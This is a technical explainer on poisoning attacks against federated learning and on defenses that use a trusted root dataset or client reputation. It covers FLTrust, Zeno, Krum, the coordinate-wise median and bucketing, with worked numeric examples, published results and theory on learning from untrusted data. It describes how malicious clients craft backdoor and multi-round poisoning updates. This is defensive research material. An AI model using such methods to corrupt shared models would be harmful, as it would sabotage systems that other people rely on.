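# Trusted Reference Data and Client Reputation as Trust Anchors Against Poisoning in Federated Learning

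## Federated learning, poisoning and the idea of a trust anchor

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Many clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies, each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the resulting change to a central server, which merges the changes into a shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google uses federated learning to predict the next word on its Android keyboard and that the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk.

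The server in federated learning never sees the clients' data and so cannot check it. A malicious client can therefore corrupt the shared model by sending a bad update, an attack called poisoning. Many defenses compare the clients with one another and discard the outliers, which works only while most clients are honest. Other defenses compare the clients with something the server already trusts, such as a small dataset that its operator has checked by hand. In security engineering, a trust anchor is something that is assumed to be trustworthy and used as the basis for trusting other things.

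### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. In each round, the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model, a long list of numbers called parameters. Each chosen client then runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error on that batch, and repeats this with the next batch. The client's update is its final model minus the one it received, a vector with one entry per parameter. The clients send their updates to the server, which averages them and adds the average to the model before the next round.

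The average gives more weight to clients with more data. If client $i$ sends the update $g_i$ and holds $|D_i|$ training examples, and the $n$ participating clients hold $N$ examples between them, federated averaging computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i|}{N}\, g_i$$

where $w_t$ is the model at the start of round $t$. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and their updates would change some parameter by +2, +1 and 0. The server changes it by 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.5.

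*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) distinguishes between cross-device and cross-silo federated learning. A cross-device federation can include up to millions of phones, but only a small subset takes part in each round. A cross-silo federation has tens to hundreds of organizations, all of which take part in every round.

### How clients poison a model

A malicious client can poison its training data or the update it sends to the server. In data poisoning, the client trains as the server asked, but on corrupted examples. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the attacker relabels a client's images of the handwritten digit "1" as "7", and the model learns to classify 1s as 7s.

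In update poisoning, the client writes its update directly. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines updates by any fixed weighted average, a single client that knows the other updates can make the result equal any vector it likes. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for a participant that may behave in any way.) For example, if ten clients have equal weights and nine honest ones send +1 for a parameter, the tenth can make the average −1 by sending −19, since (9 − 19)/10 = −1.

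Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's overall accuracy. Cao and colleagues tested one in which the attacker solves an optimization problem to find the updates that push the shared model as far as possible against the direction it would otherwise move. On a set of handwritten digits, it raised a model's error rate from 0.10 to 0.90, about the same as random guessing among ten digits, even though the server was defending the model with one of the rules described below.

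A backdoor attack trains the model to make one mistake chosen by the attacker. The malicious clients add images containing a trigger, such as a logo, to their training data and label them all as the attacker wants. Averaging all the clients' updates would dilute the effect, so the malicious clients multiply theirs by a factor much larger than 1 before sending them. The finished model returns the attacker's label when the logo appears but handles normal images as well as before, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the attack.

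Update poisoning includes data poisoning as a special case, because a client can always compute the update that poisoned data would produce and send that. Update poisoning also does more damage, judging by the earlier experiments that both Cao and colleagues and Mouri and colleagues cite.

### Discarding the outliers

Plain averaging gives one client so much power that the best-known defenses replace it. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyzes two replacements that treat each parameter separately. With the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the middle value it received, which in the example above is +1 no matter how far out the −19 lies. With the trimmed mean, the server drops a fraction β of the values from each end and averages the rest. Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates. If at most $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious,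 the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbors and adopts the update with the smallest total. The server counts only near neighbors because otherwise one malicious client could send an enormous update that drags the average of all the updates far away, and a second could send that average, which minimizes the sum of squared distances, so the server would adopt it.

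All three rules need the honest clients to outnumber the malicious ones. The trimmed mean is defined only for β below one half, and β must be at least the malicious share. The proof for Krum requires $2f + 2 < n$, so a federation of ten can have at most three malicious clients. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) covers a slightly altered Krum for any $f < n/2$, with a robustness constant of $6(1 + f/(n-2f))$, where a larger constant means a weaker guarantee. For a hundred clients, the constant is 6.75 with ten malicious clients and 153 with 49. The median stays within the range of the honest values while they are in the majority, but once they are in the minority, the attacker can put it anywhere. The server sees only the updates, so when the attacker controls most of them, the honest clients appear to be the outliers.

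The safety of this honest-majority assumption depends a good deal on who can join. Mouri and colleagues cite the view that a successful attack takes about 20% of the clients, which would be 200,000 devices in a federation of a million phones, and they think it extremely difficult to break into several hospitals at once. But they also describe attackers who run fake clients on emulators at fairly low cost, and malware that could poison updates on each infected phone without coordination. Client verification helps against fake clients but does little about malware on genuine phones. In all of these cases, the server has to assume a number of malicious clients because it cannot count them.

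### Honest clients that look odd

The original proofs for the median, the trimmed mean and Krum also assume that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. McMahan and colleagues had ruled this out from the start, because the data on a phone reflects one person's use of it, so no single user's dataset represents the population. The field calls such data heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed).

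When clients hold different data, their honest updates differ, so a rule that looks for outliers cannot tell an unusual client from a malicious one. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) illustrate this in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* with an odd number of clients that each hold either +1 or −1, in nearly equal numbers. The true mean is about 0, but the median and Krum both return +1 or −1 because no client holds a value near 0.

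They then trained a digit classifier with 20 clients, all honest, on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. In a second experiment, on balanced data, 5 of 25 clients were malicious and did nothing except copy the update of one honest client, which gives that client's data too much influence. The authors call this the mimic attack. Test accuracy in percent:

| Rule | All honest, same distribution | All honest, heterogeneous | Mimic attack, heterogeneous |
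|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.79 | 98.75 | 92.73 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 | 37.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 | 64.27 |
| Centered clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 | 91.53 |

In the middle column, Krum and the median lost accuracy even without an attack. Their models had learned little beyond the two or three most common digits. The results in the last column are worse, since plain averaging, which these rules were meant to improve on, beat both by a wide margin. No filter could have caught the copies, because they were identical to a genuine update.

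Centered clipping, in the bottom row, held up, so comparison among clients can still work. The server starts from a guess at the average and shortens any update that lies too far from the guess before averaging. Karimireddy and colleagues also repair the older rules by first averaging the updates in small random groups ("bucketing") and then applying the rule to the group averages, which resemble each other more than single updates do. However, a group with one malicious member counts as malicious, so groups of size $s$ can multiply the malicious share by up to $s$. The guarantees hold for malicious shares below one quarter with Krum and below one half with the median. Better rules can therefore cope with much of the heterogeneity, but they still need most clients to be honest.

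Cao and colleagues attribute the weakness to the lack of any "root of trust". As far as the server can tell, any client could be malicious, and it has no trusted reference for judging them. Their remedy, FLTrust, gives the server its own small, clean dataset.

### Trust that is assumed

The idea of such a fixed point comes from public-key cryptography. A browser that receives a website's public key needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to the site. The reason is usually a certificate, a statement that another party has signed with its own key, which may need a certificate too. *Certification Path Building* (Cooper et al., 2005) describes how an application follows this chain back to a key it already trusts, the trust anchor. The *trust anchor* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has several definitions, and the shortest useful one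 is "An authoritative entity for which trust is assumed." Another covers a key that a device accepts without another trusted party vouching for it, because the maker built it in or someone delivered it securely by a separate route.

Reddy and Wallace (2010), in the Internet Engineering Task Force document *Trust Anchor Management Requirements* (RFC 6024), define a trust anchor as a public key together with data that restricts what the key has authority over. They give the example of a key meant only for validating timestamps, which an application might wrongly use to validate certificates if several applications share the store that holds it. They also point out that an anchor is often a certificate signed with its own key. Such a certificate cannot prove its own authenticity, so an administrator has to check its fingerprint against an outside source.

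Most of this also applies when the trust anchor is a dataset instead of a key. In FLTrust, the server computes an update from its own small dataset (the root dataset) and weights each client's update by how well it agrees with the server's. The training process cannot certify the root dataset, just as a self-signed certificate cannot certify itself. The root dataset also has a limited scope, so images of the digits 0 to 4 are a poor basis for judging what a client has learned about 7s. The analogy is looser when it comes to verification, because a signature is either valid or invalid, while updates agree to varying degrees, and an honest client with unusual data may produce an update that agrees poorly with the server's.

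A root dataset differs from an ordinary validation set in how it is used, and the same hundred images could serve as either. Engineers use a validation set to measure a model or to choose between versions of it, so errors in the set make the measurement wrong. The server uses a root dataset in every round to decide whose updates count, so errors in it affect the model itself.

The phrase "root of trust" can also cause confusion because hardware engineers were already using it. NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* defines them as highly reliable hardware, firmware and software components that perform specific security functions. Many are built in hardware so that malware cannot tamper with what they do, according to NIST's *Roots of Trust* (2016). The entry *root of trust* in the Estonian security glossary AKIT, which takes its wording from an ISO standard, defines it as a component that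 must always behave as expected because nobody can detect its misbehavior. A hardware root of trust could help show that nobody has altered a root dataset since its owner sealed it, but not that the data was correct at the time or that it resembles the clients' data.

Reputation is a score that a server carries from round to round and builds from its earlier judgments of a client. It is therefore derived trust, closer to an intermediate certificate in a chain than to the trust anchor at the end. If the earlier judgments came from comparison with a root dataset, the reputation is only as reliable as that dataset. If they came from comparison among clients, the reputation still depends indirectly on the honest-majority assumption.

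### From counting clients to checking the reference

An outlier rule requires the share of malicious clients in a federation to stay below some limit, which is at most half. A trust anchor replaces this requirement with two others, integrity and representativeness. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the root dataset or the server that uses it, and representativeness means that the root dataset resembles the data the model should learn from.

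Both kinds of defense need a trusted server. Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable server in a footnote, and Cao and colleagues assume that the attacker does not compromise it. The anchor replaces the assumed limit on malicious clients. In the FLTrust experiments, the defense still worked when 60% of the clients were malicious and colluding. With a root dataset of fewer than 100 examples, its error rate on one version of the digits task was 0.04, the same as federated averaging reached with no attack. This experimental result does not guarantee similar performance on other tasks or against cleverer attackers, but rules that depend on an honest majority also have no guarantee when 60% of the clients are malicious.

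The exchange looks attractive because the operator can inspect a hundred examples but not a million phones. Mouri and colleagues accept that a root dataset can help against poisoning but object that it breaks federated learning's principle that the server stores no client data. The provider can keep to this principle by collecting the examples itself, as FLTrust proposes, but then it is harder to make them representative of clients' data. McMahan and colleagues wanted to train on phones because the data a company can easily get differs from the data users produce. People do not write chat messages the way they write Wikipedia, and the photos they take are probably unlike the ones on Flickr. A root dataset that a provider puts together by hand will have the same problem unless the provider takes some care over it.

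## How a clean reference dataset is used to judge updates

A server that holds a root dataset can test each client's update on it to see whether the model gets better or worse, as the earlier methods do. It can also train on the dataset and check whether the clients' updates point in the same direction as its own, as FLTrust does.

An example with two parameters makes the difference easier to see. Suppose both parameters are now 0, and the model's loss on the root dataset (the quantity that training tries to lower) is

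$$f(w) = \tfrac12\left[(w_1-2)^2 + w_2^2\right]$$

The loss is 2 at the start and 0 at (2, 0). Four clients send the updates (1.6, 1.2), (0.6, −0.8), (−10, 0) and (28, 96). The first two are honest and point roughly toward (2, 0). The third points directly away from it, and the fourth is very large and mostly perpendicular to that direction. Averaging the four with equal weights changes the model by (5.05, 24.1), which raises the loss from 2 to about 295.

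### Rejecting updates that raise the error

Fang, Cao and colleagues proposed an early version in 2020, in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, the paper that also introduced the optimized attacks on Krum and the median. They called the server's data a validation dataset. For each client, the server works out the next model twice, once with the client's update and once without it, and compares the two:

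$$I_i = L\big(w + A(\text{all updates})\big) - L\big(w + A(\text{all updates except } g_i)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the rule that combines the updates, such as averaging, and $L$ is either the error rate or the loss on the validation dataset. A large positive $I_i$ means the model performs worse with client $i$'s update than without it. The server discards the updates with the largest values and combines the rest.

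Cao and colleagues, who include three of the same authors, report that this was ineffective in many cases. The example shows one way it can go wrong. With plain averaging and the loss as the measure, the fourth client's value is about +285, so the server correctly identifies it. The other three have values of about −217, −240 and −254. They all look useful because each dilutes the fourth client's update, and the third looks the most useful because its −10 cancels part of the 28. A server that rejects two clients would therefore discard the fourth and then the first, which is honest. The average of the remaining two is (−4.7, −0.4), and the loss rises to about 22.5.

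The server could recompute the values after each rejection, which would solve this case. But if the combining rule is Krum and several malicious clients send the same update, removing one of them changes nothing because Krum can select another copy. Whenever the server tests a client as part of a mixture, the result depends on which other clients are included.

### Zeno: scoring each update on its own

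Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno*, avoided this problem by testing every update separately. They wrote for distributed training in general, where the participants are called workers and each sends a gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The server moves the model the opposite way, by $-\gamma u$ for a gradient $u$ and a learning rate $\gamma$. The score of $u$ at the current model $x$ is

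$$\text{Score}(u, x) = f_r(x) - f_r(x - \gamma u) - \rho\,\|u\|^2$$

where $f_r$ is the average loss on $n_r$ examples that the server draws anew in each round. The first two terms estimate how much the loss would fall if the server applied this gradient alone. The last term, with a small constant $\rho$, penalizes large gradients, because a faulty gradient does less harm when it is small and honest ones can cancel it more easily. The server draws its examples only after the gradients have arrived, so a malicious worker cannot tailor its gradient to them.

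The server then sorts the $m$ gradients from the highest score to the lowest, drops the last $b$ and averages the others:

$$\text{Zeno}_b = \frac{1}{m-b}\sum_{i=1}^{m-b} u_{(i)}$$

where $u_{(i)}$ is the gradient with the $i$-th highest score. The number $b$ must be at least the number of malicious workers. If it is, the honest workers alone could fill all $m-b$ places, so a malicious gradient gets a place only by scoring at least as well as an honest one. Xie and colleagues therefore regard the malicious gradients that remain as harmless, and prove that training converges as long as a single worker is honest.

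If the clients' updates in the example are the steps $-\gamma u$ and we leave out the size penalty, the first client's step lowers the loss by 1.2 and the second's by 0.7, while the third raises it by 70 and the fourth by 4,944. The penalty would only count further against the two large updates. With $b = 2$, the server averages the two honest updates to (1.1, 0.2), and the loss falls to about 0.43.

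Zeno can cope with a malicious majority, but only if the server sets $b$ high enough. If there were ten copies of the fourth client instead of one, eleven of the thirteen clients would be malicious. A server that still used $b = 2$ would average in eight of the copies and move the model by about (19.7, 69.9). A very high $b$ is safe but discards honest updates.

The Zeno experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten categories, with 20 workers, 8 or 12 of them faulty. The server scored each gradient on only four images. In one test, the faulty workers trained on wrong labels. In a harsher test, they all sent the same negated gradient. With 8 faulty workers and wrong labels, Zeno did about as well as Krum. With 12, it did much better than Krum, the median and plain averaging, and in the harsher test it was the only method whose training did not diverge. Without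 faults, it converged as fast as averaging.

Xie and colleagues tested these failures, but not an attacker that knew how Zeno works and aimed for a good score. Neither kind of failure changes the size of a gradient, which is why even plain averaging did well in the harsher test while the faulty workers were in the minority.

The method also relies on examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data. These are easy to get in a data center. Even when Xie and colleagues gave the workers different data, the server had access to the entire dataset, but a federated server has only its root dataset.

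### FLTrust: comparing directions

FLTrust also judges each update separately, but the server does not have to assume how many clients are malicious. In each round, the server trains the current model on the root dataset with the same number of training steps, batch size and learning rate as the clients, which produces the reference update $g_0$. When the clients' updates $g_1, \dots, g_n$ arrive, the server takes four steps.

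It measures how closely the direction of each update matches the reference by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions:

$$c_i = \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}$$

Negative values become zero, and what remains is the client's trust score for the round:

$$TS_i = \max(0,\, c_i)$$

The server stretches or shrinks every update to the length of the reference:

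$$\bar g_i = \frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\, g_i$$

Finally, it averages the rescaled updates with the trust scores as weights, and adds the result to the model, multiplied by a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$g = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} TS_i\, \bar g_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} TS_j}, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\, g$$

An attacker can choose both the direction and the length of an update. The trust score deals with the direction, and rescaling removes the attacker's control over the length, so multiplying a backdoor update by 100 gains the attacker nothing. Rescaling also enlarges short updates, which Cao and colleagues justify by arguing that short updates are more likely to come from honest clients.

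In the example, let the reference be (2, 0), which is the direction in which the loss falls fastest from the starting point.

| Client's update | Length | Cosine similarity | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.6, 1.2) | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | (1.6, 1.2) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | (1.2, −1.6) |
| (−10, 0) | 10 | −1.00 | 0 | excluded |
| (28, 96) | 100 | 0.28 | 0.28 | (0.56, 1.92) |

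The trust scores add up to 1.68. The first coordinate of the weighted average is (0.8 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.28 × 0.56) / 1.68, or about 1.28, and the second is (0.8 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.28 × 1.92) / 1.68 = 0.32. With $\alpha = 1$, the model moves to about (1.28, 0.32). The loss falls from 2 to about 0.31, whereas plain averaging raised it to 295.

The fourth client still has some influence. The sideways motions of the two honest clients happen to cancel, so all of the 0.32 comes from the malicious one.

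### What the geometry ensures

Two properties of the result hold for any number of malicious clients and whatever they send. The first concerns its length. Every rescaled update is exactly as long as the reference, and a weighted average of vectors of equal length is never longer than they are. Hence

$$\|g\| \le \|g_0\|$$

The second concerns its direction. The part of $\bar g_i$ that lies along the reference has length $\|g_0\|\,c_i$. For every client with a nonzero weight, $c_i$ equals $TS_i$, so the part of the result that lies along the reference is

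$$\|g_0\|\,\frac{\sum_i TS_i^2}{\sum_i TS_i}$$

This is positive if at least one client has a positive trust score. In the example it is 2 × (0.64 + 0.36 + 0.0784) / 1.68, or 1.28, as before. If no client has a positive trust score, the formula for $g$ divides by zero, and the server has to skip the round or use some other update.

But the component along the reference can be small, and the geometry doesn't otherwise limit the result. If the fourth client again has ten copies, the trust scores add up to 4.2 and the model moves by about (0.85, 1.28), more sideways than forward. As the number of copies grows, the result approaches (0.56, 1.92), about 74 degrees from the reference. A step of (0.56, 1.92) would raise the loss even on the server's own root dataset, from 2 to 2.88. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the same step would lower the loss slightly, to about 1.91. A positive component along the reference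 is enough to reduce the root loss only when the step is small.

The server can correct a sideways push in the next round if the push raised the loss on the root dataset, as any sideways push does in this example. After the step to (0.85, 1.28), the server recomputes the reference from the new position and gets about (1.15, −1.28), which points back toward the minimum. If the ten copies send (28, 96) again, their cosine similarity with the reference is negative, so their weight is zero. But a neural network has many thousands of parameters or more, and a root dataset of 100 images leaves many directions in which the model can change with little effect on those images. The reference does not point back against pushes in those directions, so an attacker can push the same way round after round.

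The freedom this leaves an attacker depends on the model, the data and the step size, so it has to be measured experimentally.

### The tests of 2021

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, counting two versions of the MNIST handwritten digits separately. The images are spread evenly among the clients in MNIST-0.1 and unevenly in MNIST-0.5. For MNIST-0.5, they divided 100 clients into ten groups, one for each digit, and gave each image to its digit's group with probability 0.5. They used the same uneven split for CIFAR-10 and for Fashion-MNIST, which has small pictures of clothing. CH-MNIST has 5,000 images of tissue from colorectal cancer patients, and HAR has motion data from the smartphones of 30 people, each of whom was a client.

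Cao and colleagues drew the root dataset's 100 examples at random from the clients' pooled data and then removed them from it, so the server's data was as representative as possible. By default, 20% of the clients were malicious, and the attackers knew the server's rule and every client's data and updates. The tests included existing attacks and an adaptive attack, which searches in each round for the updates that do the most damage to FLTrust in particular.

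The table gives error rates. The attacked columns show the highest error across four untargeted attacks, including the adaptive one. The "best older rule" is whichever of Krum, the trimmed mean and the median had the lowest error under its own worst attack. The last column gives the share of malicious clients at which FLTrust still had about the same error under the adaptive attack as averaging had without an attack.

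| Dataset | Averaging, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, worst attack | Best older rule, worst attack | Malicious share tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 | over 60% |
| MNIST-0.5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.23 | over 40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.27 | up to 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.72 | up to 60% |
| HAR | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.13 | up to 40% |
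| CH-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.47 | over 40% |

Under attack, FLTrust's error was at most 0.04 higher than that of plain averaging without an attack. The older rules did much worse, even though the server gave Krum and the trimmed mean the exact number of malicious clients. Backdoor triggers worked on at most 3% of the test examples against FLTrust, but on all of them against plain averaging on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and MNIST-0.5.

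The figures in the last column are imprecise. For MNIST-0.5, the paper also states that FLTrust withstands up to 90% malicious clients under the existing and adaptive attacks, so "over 40%" is true but understates the result. On HAR, FLTrust stayed close to unattacked averaging only up to 40% malicious clients, so these tests do not show that it works without an honest majority on every task.

The other tests varied the size of the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples and the number of clients from 50 to 400. A hundred examples were enough on MNIST-0.5, and larger datasets helped only slightly. FLTrust converged about as fast as plain averaging and added no work for the clients.

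All of this describes FLTrust in 2021, tested against attacks from that time. The adaptive attack was the hardest test, but it optimizes the damage of a single round and uses random perturbations to estimate how to improve its updates. A better search might find a more damaging attack, and Cao and colleagues leave stronger attacks to future work.

### Which parts of FLTrust matter

Cao and colleagues also removed or changed parts of FLTrust one at a time and repeated the attacks on MNIST-0.5.

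| Variant | Error, no attack | Highest error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Root dataset only, no clients | 0.21 | – |
| Reference update included in the average | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| Negative cosine similarities kept | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Only long updates rescaled | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Full FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.06 |

In the first row, a model trained on the 100 root examples alone gets 21% of the test digits wrong. Adding the clients' updates lowers the error to 5%, and it stays at 5 or 6% even when a fifth of the clients are malicious. The root dataset is much too small to train a good model, but it is large enough for the server to judge roughly which updates point in the right direction. A server with trustworthy data therefore does better by using the clients' updates than by training on its own data alone.

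Setting negative similarities to zero is essential. Without this step, updates that point against the reference stay in the average, and the error is 0.28 even when there is no attack. Rescaling matters mainly against backdoor attacks, which raised the error to 0.94 without it, while untargeted attacks raised it to at most 0.08. Enlarging short updates as well makes little difference, so the argument that short updates tend to be honest matters little in practice.

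In the second row, the server adds its own reference update to the average with a trust score of 1, and the error under the adaptive attack jumps to 0.94. Cao and colleagues explain that the root dataset is small and may be unrepresentative, so giving it so much weight reduces the influence of honest clients. That can explain the rise from 0.05 to 0.07 without an attack, but it hardly explains 0.94. A model trained on the reference data alone has an error of only 0.21, and adding the reference update to an average turns the result toward it. They do not discuss the 0.94 further.

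### Later attacks

Two later papers, which both tested FLTrust against newer attacks, come to very different results.

In 2026, Mouri and colleagues compared ten ways of combining updates when 20% of clients were malicious. In their own attack, XFED, the compromised clients do not communicate with each other or know which defense the server uses. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each rule lost to the stronger of XFED's two variants on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase, a 100-class dataset of customers' purchases. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates that Krum ranks best, and FLAME removes outliers with a threshold that adapts to the updates.

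| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 81.43 | 76.54 | 67.53 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 12.21 | 26.12 | 36.31 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.19 | 51.22 | 43.43 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.50 | 21.93 | 17.48 |
| FLAME | 79.24 | 67.53 | 52.90 |
| FLTrust | 7.35 | 8.77 | 8.83 |

FLTrust lost the least in all three columns. Across the eight set-ups in the main comparison, it lost at most 8.83 points to XFED and at most 12.25 to any attack. It also remained robust when the share of malicious clients rose to 30%, and in a simulation of 10,000 clients with 1% taking part in each round. Mouri and colleagues recommend it wherever the server can collect a small trusted root dataset, and Multi-Krum otherwise, as long as fewer than 20% of the clients are malicious.

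The result is good, but weaker than the one from 2021. Losing 8 or 12 points is a lot compared with the earlier 0.04, and these losses are measured from FLTrust's own accuracy without an attack, which was sometimes lower than that of averaging. On CIFAR-10, for example, FLTrust reached 80.2% without an attack and averaging reached 86.54%. Compared with unattacked averaging, as in the 2021 tests, FLTrust under its worst attack was 4.7 to 17.4 points less accurate, depending on the set-up. The models and training schedules differed from those of 2021, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but the newer ones do not support the claim that FLTrust under attack is as accurate as averaging without one.

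The comparison probably also favors FLTrust, because it included no attack designed against that method. The only attack tailored to specific aggregation rules has no version for FLTrust, so Mouri and colleagues ran it only on averaging, the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. They did not repeat the 2021 adaptive attack. They also may have run a different version of FLTrust, since they describe the trust score as depending partly on a client's past behavior, which plays no role in the published method.

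The second paper, *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024, presented at a computer vision conference in 2025), is much less favorable. Xie, Fang and Gong found that earlier attacks partly undo their own work. In a test against the trimmed-mean defense, the poisoned updates of two such attacks often pushed a parameter up in one round and down in the next, and the model eventually recovered from the stronger attack. Their own attack, PoisonedFL, uses fake clients that keep pushing in the same direction throughout training without knowing the defense or any honest client's data.

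They tested plain averaging and eight defenses, including FLTrust, on five datasets, with 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones. The error rate rose by 15.84 to 90.67 points across the 45 combinations, so FLTrust's error rate must have risen by at least 15.84 points on every dataset. In 29 combinations, the model ended up at or near random guessing. Fang and Gong had also worked on FLTrust, so this is not an independent test, though they had no obvious reason to make their own defense look bad.

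Mouri and colleagues also tested PoisonedFL, which lowered FLTrust's performance by at most 7.2 points in their main comparison. They write that the attack is very sensitive to its settings and does not transfer well to small federations where every client takes part in every round. That explanation is incomplete, because PoisonedFL also lowered FLTrust's performance by only 1.98 and 3.6 points in their two simulations of large federations.

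The length of training may be a better explanation. Mouri and colleagues trained for 275 rounds on MNIST, while the MNIST runs that Xie and colleagues describe lasted well over 2,000. An attack that builds up a little in each round has far fewer rounds to take effect in the shorter runs. Neither paper tests this directly, but a test would be useful to operators who train for a long time.

The PoisonedFL results fit the geometry. FLTrust limits the length of each round's step, but many limited steps in the same direction can still move the model far if the drift does not show up on the root dataset. The 2021 adaptive attack could not exploit this because it was planned one round at a time. Xie and colleagues make the related point that, for robust rules in general, limiting how far the parameters move does not guarantee a small change in the error rate.

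## What has been proved about trusted references

Unlike tests, a proof would also cover attacks that nobody has tried. It is clear in theory why a server needs a trusted reference, but what has been proved about Zeno and FLTrust is much weaker than the two papers suggest.

### Why the updates alone cannot settle it

Suppose 100 clients train a digit classifier, and 60 of them follow the server's instructions but relabel each digit $d$ as $9-d$, so a 7 becomes a 2. They send genuine updates for a different task. In a second federation, where $9-d$ is the correct label, the same 60 clients are honest and the other 40 have relabeled their data.

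The server receives the same 100 updates in both federations, so any rule that uses only those updates produces the same model in both. No digit $d$ equals $9-d$, so any label the model gives an image is wrong in at least one federation. The model's two error rates therefore add up to at least 1, and a rule with 5% error in the second federation has at least 95% error in the first.

The honest-majority assumption resolves this by ruling out the first federation. The assumption doesn't help when each side has 50 clients, which is why proofs for rules without a reference cover only malicious shares below half. For example, the method in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) uses a kind of median of averaged gradients and tolerates $q$ malicious machines out of $m$ as long as $2(1+\epsilon)q \le m$ for some fixed $\epsilon > 0$. With 100 machines, that allows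 at most 49 malicious ones, and no other way of comparing updates can tolerate more.

One correctly labeled picture of a 7 is enough to tell the two federations apart, but it must come from a source other than the clients.

### Choosing from a short list

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) turned this observation into a theory. It assumes that a fraction $\alpha$ of the data comes from the distribution of interest and the rest can be anything, including data an adversary chose to mislead. When $\alpha$ is one half, the fake data may match the real data except for a shifted mean, and then nothing in the dataset shows which mean is right.

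Charikar and colleagues asked whether such symmetries are the only real obstacle. If so, an algorithm that can't find the one right answer might still produce a short list that contains it. This is plausible because bad data either resembles the good data and shifts the result only slightly, or differs a lot and forms a separate cluster. They proved that this approach works for a broad class of problems with convex losses. For estimating a mean, one answer on the list has an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the good data and $\alpha$ is the fraction of data that is good.

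A small verified sample is then enough to identify the right answer in the list. For $m$ candidates, the number of verified points needed grows like $\log m$, because the chance that a wrong candidate fits the verified points better than the right one falls exponentially with the number of points. A list of a million candidates needs twice as many verified points as a list of a thousand.

The reduction also works the other way. If $k$ verified points are enough to learn something, a learner without verified points can draw random groups of $k$ points from the untrusted data and compute an answer from each group. If a fraction $\alpha = 0.4$ of the data is clean and $k = 3$, a random group is clean with probability 0.064, so 70 groups include a clean one about 99% of the time, though the learner won't know which one it is.

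Trusted data cannot help if the rest of the data contains no information. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) gives the exact limit for a simple case in which reviewers each judge $r$ randomly chosen items as true or false. If good reviewers make no mistakes, a constant number of verified items is enough to recover nearly all the others as long as the share of good reviewers exceeds $1/2^r$. With ten items each, more than one reviewer in 1,024 must be good. At or below the limit, the bad reviewers can answer so that the reviews reveal nothing about the items. For example, with two items each and a quarter of the reviewers good, the rest can split evenly among the three wrong pairs of answers, so every pair is equally common.

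The price of the result is an enormous number of reviewers, more than $n^r$ for $n$ items. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, pay a similar price in a setting closer to model updates, where the good points are vectors of $d$ numbers scattered around an unknown mean in a bell curve with variance 1 in every direction. Someone who averages trusted points alone needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ of them to get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the mean. With the help of the untrusted data, the number of trusted points need only be of the order of

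$$\frac{\log L}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad L = \exp\left(O\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\right)$$

where $L$ is the length of the list. The dimension $d$ has dropped out. But the untrusted sample must contain at least $d^{O(\log L)} + \exp(L)$ points. If the hidden constants are 1, then for $\alpha = 1/4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the list has about 2,200 entries and $\exp(L)$ is a number with more than 900 digits. No federation has that many clients.

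These theorems all assume that the trusted sample comes from the same distribution as the good data. They also show that choosing among candidates supplied by others takes few trusted examples, while estimating a high-dimensional quantity takes many. Zeno uses its trusted data to choose among the clients' updates. FLTrust uses its data to estimate a gradient and then compares the updates with that estimate.

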